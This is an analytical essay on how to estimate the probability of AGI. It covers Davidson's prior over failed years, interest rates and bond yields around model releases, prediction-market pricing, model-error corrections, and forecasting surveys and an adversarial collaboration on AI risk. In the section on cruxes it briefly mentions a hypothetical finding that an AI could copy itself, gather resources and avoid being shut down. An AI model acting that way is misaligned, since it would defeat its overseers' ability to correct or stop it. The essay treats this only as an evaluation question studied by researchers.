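Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, f, the chance of success in the first year of trying. He kept Laplace's one imaginary success and added more imaginary failures. If f is 1/300, the forecaster starts as though 300 earlier attempts had produced one success. After n real failures, there is still one success, now among 1/f + n attempts, so the chance of success next year is

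1 / (1/f + n).

The chance of failure next year is therefore (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). If next year fails, both the top and the bottom of this fraction go up by one for the year after. When the forecaster multiplies these fractions for m years, the bottom of each cancels the top of the next, which leaves (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1) as the chance that all m years fail. Subtracting this from 1 gives

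P(success within the next m years) = m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

With f = 1/300, 64 failed years and a 16-year window, the result is 16/379, or 4.2%. With f = 1/2, it is Laplace's 20%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an even chance that AGI arrives within 299 years of the start of research. The table shows how the result changes with f.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Chance in 2021–2036 | Chance in the century from 2021 |
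|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 47% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 38% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 22% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.52% | 3.2% |
| 1/100,000,000 | about 100 million years | 0.000016% | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The 64 failures have little effect in the lower rows. They cut the yearly chance by more than half if f is 1/50, but only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064 if f is 1/1,000. Someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years isn't surprised by 64 years without it. According to Davidson, a probability much below 5% by 2036 therefore has to come mainly from assuming, before counting any failed attempts, that AGI is very hard to build.

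### Choosing the inputs

To choose f, Davidson looked for classes of events that resemble the invention of AGI. He gave most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. On an optimistic reading, AGI had an even chance of arriving within 50 years, which makes f about 1/50. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so he also gave a conservative estimate of 1/300 and a lower bound of 1/3,000.

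Davidson's other reference classes gave similar figures. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, and if history contains two of them, f should be below 1/130. Mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. He had the best data for this class but thought it was the least relevant. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, a high f for all of them would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects, which suggested an upper limit of 1/100. Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

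The start date matters less, unless it is extremely early. With f at 1/300, counting failures from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8% by 2036 instead of 4.2%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted for only 139 modern years, and the estimate rose to 3.1%.

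Davidson also defined a trial as a given percentage increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, rather than as a calendar year. Both were growing quickly, so he expected many more trials between 2021 and 2036 than there are calendar years. His central estimate of the probability of AGI in that period was 4% with years as trials, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power.

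Davidson combined these versions using weights he chose by intuition, including an initial 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. His estimate was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Hadshar quotes a team of XPT forecasters who gave his 2060 estimate as 13%, a figure they took from Karnofsky's summary. Other inputs Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

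Davidson also checked whether the answer would change if AGI required several achievements in sequence, as it does in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation. The chance of success was far lower in the first few decades, but later it came within a factor of two of the simple model's, because by then the forecaster can't rule out that only one step remains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got a much lower figure because they claimed to know that many difficult steps were left, and how difficult they were. The formula gives their 0.4% for the 20 years from 2023 only if f is about 1/4,900, which is below Davidson's lower bound. However, his definition of AGI is less demanding than theirs, since it covers only cognitive tasks and requires neither robots nor large-scale use.

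### What a count of failures leaves out

Davidson compared his forecaster to someone isolated since 1956 who received only yearly reports on how much research was happening and whether AGI existed yet, and who knew nothing else about what AI systems could do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the evidence this forecaster lacks suggests the figures are too low. Six more years without AGI reduce the yearly chance at f = 1/300 from 1/364 to 1/370, and the formula gives 0.8% for the three years from 2027 to 2029. The Metaculus forecasters, who can see what the systems do, gave 25% by 2029.

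The formula also can't represent the belief, implied by the XPT superforecasters' medians, that AGI is unlikely now but likely later. Each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next year, so the chance is always highest in the first year. Counting research effort or computing power as trials, instead of years, captures part of this belief.

### Who could defend one in a million

The last row of the table corresponds to the commenter who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. Past failures alone could not have led him to that figure. Even if every one of the roughly 300,000 years since our species appeared counted as a failed attempt, the chance for the next century would still be about 0.03%, hundreds of times higher than his estimate. He must have started with either a first-trial probability of around one in 100 million or near certainty that AGI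 is impossible. In the second case, if f is 1/300 when AGI is possible, a possible AGI has a 22% chance of arriving in the next century, so he could allow only about one chance in 200,000 that AGI is possible.

His best defence would be to reject Davidson's comparison classes. AGI might belong with time machines and teleporters, which people have imagined in detail but which never arrive. Fields such as physics and medicine are also on Davidson's list because they succeeded. But he would still need to estimate how often imagined technologies arrive. If one in 10,000 eventually does, the chance for AGI is up to a hundred times the commenter's figure, and nobody has a list of imagined technologies long enough to support a rate of one in a million. AGI also differs from a time machine because human brains already do what AGI would do, and well-funded organisations are trying to build it.

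The objection about comparison classes is more damaging to estimates in the ordinary range. One person sees AGI as a hard problem in computer science, another as an event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and they can't determine from the data which view is right. In Davidson's figures, the probability of AGI by 2036 ranges from about 0.5% to 12% depending on this choice. A forecaster's estimate of 1% based on past failures therefore mostly reflects which comparison seemed natural to the forecaster. Some readers of the report went further and denied that the idea of a "first trial" at AGI is clear enough to have a probability.

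### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have reason to consider what AI systems can do, because they lose money if they misjudge the future. Market prices might therefore reflect their beliefs about AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) looked for evidence of these beliefs in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. In both cases, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates.

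In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong, in which case anyone who bets on higher rates can expect to profit.

A simple calculation shows how small a probability this method could detect. Suppose a safe bond pays $1 in 30 years, but an AI that arrives before then makes the dollar worthless to its owner, because everyone is either dead or has all they could want. If the probability of this is P, the bond is worth only 1 − P times what it would otherwise be worth, and its yearly yield rises by about

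(1 − P)^(−1/30) − 1.

A probability of 50% adds 2.3 percentage points a year to interest rates, 10% adds 0.35, 1% adds 0.03, and one in a million adds 0.000003. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against a high probability of AI with extreme effects, but they can't be used to distinguish 1% from one in a million, because the difference in rates is much smaller than the ordinary movements of the bond market.

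The argument conflicts with the expert panel's forecasts, which imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. That chance would add about 2 percentage points to the annual yield on a bond maturing in 2050 if AGI were certain to bring extinction or unlimited wealth. In the Mercatus Center's podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates. Perhaps investors disagree with the panel or expect AGI to have milder effects, or perhaps the theory is wrong.

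### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Economic growth "is not really one thing", according to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If growth just means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich. But if AI leads to new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might want to save as much as possible to afford them, and faster growth would then push interest rates down.

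The effect of expected AI on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI takes over human work, and interest rates rise. In a later model, AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The gains in this kind of model go mostly to people who own risky assets, such as shares. The households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds can expect to consume less, so they save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Maresca's conclusion that people should be cautious about inferring market expectations of transformative AI from bond yields.

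The extinction half of the argument depends on people acting on their fears. A person who expects the world to end may see little point in borrowing heavily, since they will have to repay the debt if the world survives.

### Bond yields when new models come out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, such as government debt and ageing populations. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore looks at changes in US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The first version used releases from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

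Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme was 3.9% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, but 13% for 30 days. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence that yields respond to AI news is moderately strong for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

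They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved earlier around 17 of the release dates and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, although on the simple theory those releases should have raised yields.

If the simple theory is nevertheless right, the average release lowered either expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. The second reading is hard to believe because all 30 declines, if permanent, would add up to almost 3 percentage points. Investors would have had to start in 2022 with a yearly probability of about 3% or more and become less worried as AI improved.

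Other economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expect faster growth to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, not that they are becoming gloomier about growth. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors take transformative AI seriously, and that their data could not settle why yields fall. Nobody can infer the probability of AGI from yields without knowing whether a higher probability raises or lowers them.

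Company spending suggests more optimism than the level of interest rates does. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, this spending makes sense only if the firms expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. But a firm can expect large profits from AI without expecting AGI, so this spending doesn't give a probability of AGI either.

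### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, traders can bet on an event directly. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so people usually read a "yes" price of 14 cents as a probability of 14%, though this can be very wrong for small probabilities and distant dates.

Suppose a contract on AGI runs for four years, safe investments pay 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on deposits. A trader who is certain that AGI won't arrive can buy "no" for $1 minus the "yes" price. Putting 85.5 cents in a safe investment would also produce $1 after four years, so the bet is worth making only if "no" costs less than that and "yes" costs more than 14.5 cents. In general, the "yes" price has to exceed

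1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

for an interest rate r and a term of T years. At 4%, that is 3.8 cents for a one-year contract.

Buyers of "yes" also forgo interest on their money. If everybody agrees that the probability is 1%, nobody should pay more than about 0.9 cents for "yes" in the four-year contract, and nobody should bet against it unless the price is above 15.4 cents. Between those prices, none of them has a reason to trade, so a few enthusiasts could hold the price at 10 cents without giving sceptics an incentive to push it down.

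The displayed percentage may not be a price at which anyone can trade. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows 7% for a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying "yes" costs 11.1 cents, while buying "no" costs 96.8 cents, which makes sense only for someone who puts the probability below 3.2%. The 7% is about halfway between 3.2% and 11.1%. Prices on the page are in tenths of a cent. A tenth of a cent corresponds to a probability of one in a thousand, so a market like this cannot show a probability of one in a million.

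AGI contracts have the further problem of needing a clear rule for deciding who won. The contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and OpenAI itself is the source for verification. An undated listing gives prices of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A similar Polymarket contract on an announcement before 2027 stood at 14% on 18 May 2026, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026).

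Interest forgone over the contract's remaining seven and a half months could account for only about 2.4 of those 14 cents. Much of the rest may reflect the chance that OpenAI claims to have built AGI, whether or not other people agree. A trader who thought real AGI had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving in 2026 could still sensibly buy the contract as a bet that OpenAI would make that claim. If Google or Anthropic built AGI first and OpenAI made no announcement, everyone who had bet on "yes" would lose.

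## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Forecasters can reach a very small probability of AGI by multiplying steps or by counting past failures, but either method might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this possibility matters most when the probability is tiny. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the cases in which the argument is unsound:

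P(X) = P(X, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X, given an unsound argument) × P(unsound)

In their example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second term of the sum, which is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

Now take a model that gives AGI a one-in-a-million chance of arriving this century. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and a 2% chance of AGI if it is, should calculate

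0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The model's own figure supplies less than a thousandth of this total. If the model had given one in a billion instead, the answer would still be about one in a thousand.

The 2% is the hardest input to choose, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It should be the probability the forecaster would give without the model. Davidson estimated about 20% by 2100 from a count of past failures, and replacing the 2% with that figure raises the total to 1%. The possibility of error adds no more than one in a million only if the chance that the model is wrong is at most one in 20,000 with the 2% figure, or one in 200,000 with Davidson's.

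Larger estimates change much less. If there is a 10% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step framework is wrong, and the probability of AGI by 2043 in that case is 10%, the lowest figure among the contest judges, their estimate rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. That contradicts the paper's title but is still far below the judges' range. The same assumptions would lower the XPT superforecasters' estimate for 2050 only from 20.5% to 19.5%.

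Doubt about an argument nearly always raises a tiny probability, because almost every alternative is higher, and it similarly lowers a probability close to 100%. If a forecaster's model gives AGI a 99.9% chance of arriving by 2100, but the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and an even chance of AGI by 2100 if it is, their estimate should be about 97%.

### How often arguments fail

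Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful work contains serious errors. Journals had retracted about six per 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. In hospitals, where staff have strong reason to be careful, about 1–2% of drug doses were wrong. A 5% chance of error in a forecast about an unprecedented technology therefore looks modest.

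An argument can go wrong in its background theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

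Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate may have all three kinds of weakness, in the computing power it assumes for a brain, the steps it includes that AGI might skip, and the way it treats costs of exactly $25 an hour.

Physicists faced this problem when some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an error in the analysis. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars, but people could only ever find themselves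 on a planet that had survived.

Their corrected limit was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw in a reassuring argument therefore doesn't show that the danger is real. The probability of disaster if the argument is unsound can be very small, so people who use the formula to raise an estimate need a reason for the value they give that probability.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a much lower probability, below 10^−40, that a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. But Mangano and Steven Giddings had also published a safety analysis that dealt with error better than any single calculation could, because each of its arguments covered cases in which the one before it failed.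 They argued that a black hole made in the collider would evaporate. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and the Earth would already have been exposed to the same danger from cosmic rays. If black holes were both stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars would limit how quickly they could grow.

A sceptic about AGI could try the same approach. If three independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 8,000. If AGI would have a 2% chance of arriving in that case, the possibility of error adds only 2.5 in a million to its overall probability. This is probably the most promising way to defend a figure near one in a million, but the arguments would have to be independent. The usual arguments that AGI is far away are that researchers lack the right algorithms, that computers are too weak and that machines learn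 too slowly. One discovery about how intelligence works could undermine all three, and 2% would then look much too low.

Ord and colleagues accepted that their own argument might also be wrong. Even someone who thinks the argument is 90% likely to be wrong, and who would otherwise accept the model's estimate of one in a million, should raise the estimate in the AGI example to about one in 10,000 (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001).

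### One error in a million predictions

Scott Alexander's *On Overconfidence*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2015, was a reply to the commenter who gave human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance this century. Alexander argued that someone entitled to that much confidence should make about one mistake in a million similar statements. At 25 statements a page, a million predictions about the next century of science and technology would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and only one prediction could be wrong.

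Alexander also imagined a bet that wins $1 for every correct statement made with this confidence and loses $1 million for every wrong one. Most people would take the bet on tomorrow's sunrise but not on a prediction about a century of AI research. Laboratory studies find that people who claim near certainty are wrong far more often than they expect.

His next premise was that experts have a poor record of predicting what technology can't do. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande told the French Academy that hot-air balloons were impossible, less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers flew one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it.

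These examples are famous because they were wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the machines that experts correctly said would not be built, so the three can't give an error rate. But if experts were wrong only once in a million predictions, it would normally take about three million predictions to produce three mistakes, and leading scientists have surely made far fewer about new technology. None of the three men gave a probability, so their mistakes don't show how low a careful expert's estimate should go. They are better evidence against one in a million than against 1%.

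Alexander then described two routes to AI that the commenter had probably not considered. Scientists might have a 1% chance of engineering people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and those people might have a 1% chance of inventing AI within the century. Multiplying the two gives one in 10,000. Or there might be a 10% chance that the hard part of building a mind is over once researchers reach the level of a rat, and a 10% chance that they reach it this century, which gives one in 100. The probabilities of separate routes add up, so the total can be very low only if every route is improbable.

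He overstated one consequence by thinking the commenter was committed to a less than one-in-a-million chance that people would greatly enhance human intelligence. The commenter was committed only to a tiny chance that they would do so and then build AI as a result. The commenter could have thought enhancement quite likely while being almost sure that it wouldn't lead to AI. The argument also works only if the 1% and 10% figures have some basis. A person who assigns a 1% chance to everything they can't rule out will find many routes to almost any outcome.

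The last premise was that informed people disagree. When two equally intelligent and well-informed people are nearly certain of opposite things, and neither can persuade the other, both should suspect that they have missed something. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the website Less Wrong, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, while about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that they don't. At that level of confidence, fewer than one of these 250 people should have been wrong, but at least 80 were, whichever group was right. The commenter disagreed with highly cited AI researchers who gave a probability of more than 70% to the event he thought nearly impossible. Those researchers might share a bias in favour of their own field, but he would need to be extraordinarily sure that they did to justify his own estimate.

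Alexander, like Ord and colleagues, concluded that nobody can claim one-in-a-million confidence in a forecast without similar confidence in the method behind it. He cited a group of investment bankers who had calculated a one in 10^135 chance that their trading strategy would miss its targets in a given year. It missed them the next year, during the financial crisis that began in 2007.

### Where tiny probabilities are sound

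People often give probabilities below one in a million and are right to do so. Alexander pointed out that he could fill his 27 volumes with correct predictions by listing a million lottery players and writing that each would lose. He could be that confident because the draw works in a known way, with many tickets and one winner. Mathematical theorems are a less obvious example. If 5,000 major theorems have survived an average of 200 years of scrutiny, those million theorem-years without a disproof support a probability of around one in a million that somebody will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year.

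A hypothesis can also be improbable because it covers a tiny part of the possibilities. A bad darts player can be almost certain of missing a spot that takes up a millionth of the board. Similarly, an atheist needn't give a particular god a 50% chance of existing just because the god either exists or doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls singling out one such possibility without evidence "privileging the hypothesis". But people can divide up the possibilities badly. About 150 million Americans were eligible to become president in 2016, but it would have been absurd to give Hillary Clinton a one in 150 million chance when polls showed she was a leading candidate.

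No single minimum probability could suit every claim. Someone who gave at least 0.01%, the lowest option in the 2015 calculator, to everything logically possible would have to give that much to the claim that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They would also have to give it to AGI first arriving on each of the 36,500 days of the next century, and those probabilities would add up to at least 365%.

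Ord and colleagues discussed dropping a pencil because critics feared that the paper's reasoning would forbid everything. They replied that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This explains why people can ignore the risk when making decisions, but not what probability to give the disaster. Their formula doesn't require a minimum probability, because an absurd claim usually remains absurd even if an argument against it turns out to be unsound.

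From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* gives a more ambitious defence of very small probabilities. It criticises people who distrust every particular story about extinction from AI but still put the risk at a few per cent. It argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. The chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for forty coins it is less than one in a trillion. More complicated systems can behave similarly. In a large network with random connections, a small increase in the number of connections can take a path that visits every point exactly once from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present.

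The examples show that complexity alone doesn't justify a probability of 1% or 5%, but not that AI is on the side of the threshold where the probability is close to 0. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is already on the other side should give the outcome a probability of about 10%, however sharp the threshold is. Even the coin example assumes that the coins are fair. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all forty have heads on both sides, the probability of forty heads is about one in a thousand.

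The essay cites earlier industrial and scientific revolutions, which ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence. This is a good reason not to assume that a trend will continue. But there have been only a handful of such revolutions, which isn't enough to support a probability as low as one in a million, and few people in them were trying to build a thinking machine.

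From the New World also replies to the model-error argument, saying that a well-supported conclusion should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or identifies a specific flaw, and that worrying about unspecified errors is closer to theology. That rule is sensible for deciding which theories to use in everyday work, but it is too lenient for a probability of one in a billion. The Brookhaven analysis, for example, contained a flaw for years before anyone could identify it.

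One of the essay's readers had been adding up small probabilities for several specific disasters, and he wondered whether he had good reasons for each one or was simply reluctant to say zero. His doubt is a problem for people who give a low percentage, and it is the best reply to Alexander's argument from overlooked routes. Each route needs its own evidence, because adding fifty unsupported guesses of 0.1% gives an unsupported total of about 5%.

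### Which kind of claim AGI is

A lottery's rules let us calculate the odds of winning, but nobody has a tested model for calculating the probability of AGI from facts about AI research. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that cost-benefit analysis often has to rely on contested expert judgement, and that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it was lost had no large statistical trials either. Expert judgement can justify a low probability of AGI, but it can hardly justify one in a million when many experts give 50% or more.

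Some claims about AGI's arrival are much narrower than others. The claim that it will arrive on a particular day is very narrow, and even the expert panel's 1.7% a year works out at about one in 21,000 a day. The claim that it will meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's demanding definition within their twenty-year window is fairly narrow. The claim that AGI of any kind will arrive by any route at any time in a century is much broader.

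The chance that a random arrangement of matter would be intelligent is weak evidence about whether a deliberate search for AGI will succeed. A sceptic might still doubt that AGI will be built because almost no arrangement of matter is intelligent, but the same reasoning would rule out aircraft. Alexander used the old comparison of a tornado blowing through a junkyard, which would almost never assemble a Boeing 747. Engineers can build 747s because they look for the rare arrangements that fly, and AI companies are searching for intelligent ones in the same way.

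AGI within a century therefore lacks the features that justify assigning very small probabilities to other events. A low estimate is much easier to defend for a short window or a demanding definition. Someone who allows for model error can still reasonably estimate a 1% chance by a near date, but an estimate of one in a million for the century would require a degree of confidence that nobody has shown how to justify.

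### An attempt to settle the disagreement by argument

If informed disagreement is a reason for doubt, people whose estimates differ a hundredfold might be expected to move closer once they understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found otherwise in the XPT, where four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers blamed shallow engagement or a shortage of people who could explain the case for concern.

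The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of them.

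The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It was not about when AGI would arrive. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk.

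| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 (median) | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 (median) | 1% | 32% |

The ratio between the groups' medians fell from 250 to about 170. This small change came partly from events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI was getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The lowest estimate rose from one in a billion to one in a million, but one sceptic's increase only corrected a typing error, so this may not have been a change of mind.

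Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. By the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments much as the other group did. Sceptics said that killing everyone is very hard and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Each side had chosen a different outcome to divide into steps, and multiplying the probabilities of those steps made that outcome look unlikely.

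Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100. This counts against a one-in-a-million estimate for AGI this century, because even people chosen for their low estimates of extinction thought its arrival very likely. The groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

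The cruxes explained little of the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Arithmetic also limits how likely a sceptic can think they are to raise their estimate a lot. If the current estimate is 0.1%, the chance of later raising it to 1% or more can't be above 10%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

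Under the model-error formula, someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the concerned group's figure of 20% was correct would have to put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or more. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% implies at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group was right, which is very little after two months of talking to well-informed opponents.

But averaging also favours whoever gives the larger number. Giving the two final medians equal weight would have produced about 10%, which is half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'. Sceptics can fairly ask why an alarming forecast should have so much influence without a track record to support it.

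They were also less willing than the concerned group to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about this. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because precedent counts against the prediction. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one isn't good enough. He added that the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, because people who believe they are preventing extinction see their work as extraordinarily important.

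Stubbornness of this kind is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars could test their disagreements by running experiments together, which isn't possible for forecasts about 2100. Most of the institute's shorter-range questions will have answers in 2030, but its researchers were unsure how much success on those should increase trust in a forecast for the end of the century.

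## Whether a very small probability can be measured and checked

Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may have no particular number in mind, and the number they give can depend heavily on how the researcher asks for it. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it asked members of the public some of the XPT's questions about human extinction. In a survey of 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages, the median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the XPT's superforecasters and its experts.

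The researchers then went back to the same group with a list of about ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, participants answered by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction, 750,000 times lower than the first answer, and to one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower.

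### Odds and examples

The researchers replaced percentages with odds and added examples at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much each change mattered. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader blamed the odds, because people mostly come across odds in connection with lotteries and other long shots. Another suspected the examples. A third proposed testing the two separately by having some people answer in percentages after seeing rare examples, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

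A later survey by the institute suggests that the examples account for at least part of the change. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that when his team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. These people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. Their choices don't show whether odds would have lowered the answers without examples.

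The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. People may therefore have had a fairly steady opinion about AI's share of the danger, but hardly any about its overall size. The 2015 calculator had a similar weakness. A user who only meant "very unlikely" would have chosen the lowest option, 0.01%, while the indignant commenter used the everyday phrase "1 in a million". The two answers differ by a factor of 100 but could express the same vague belief.

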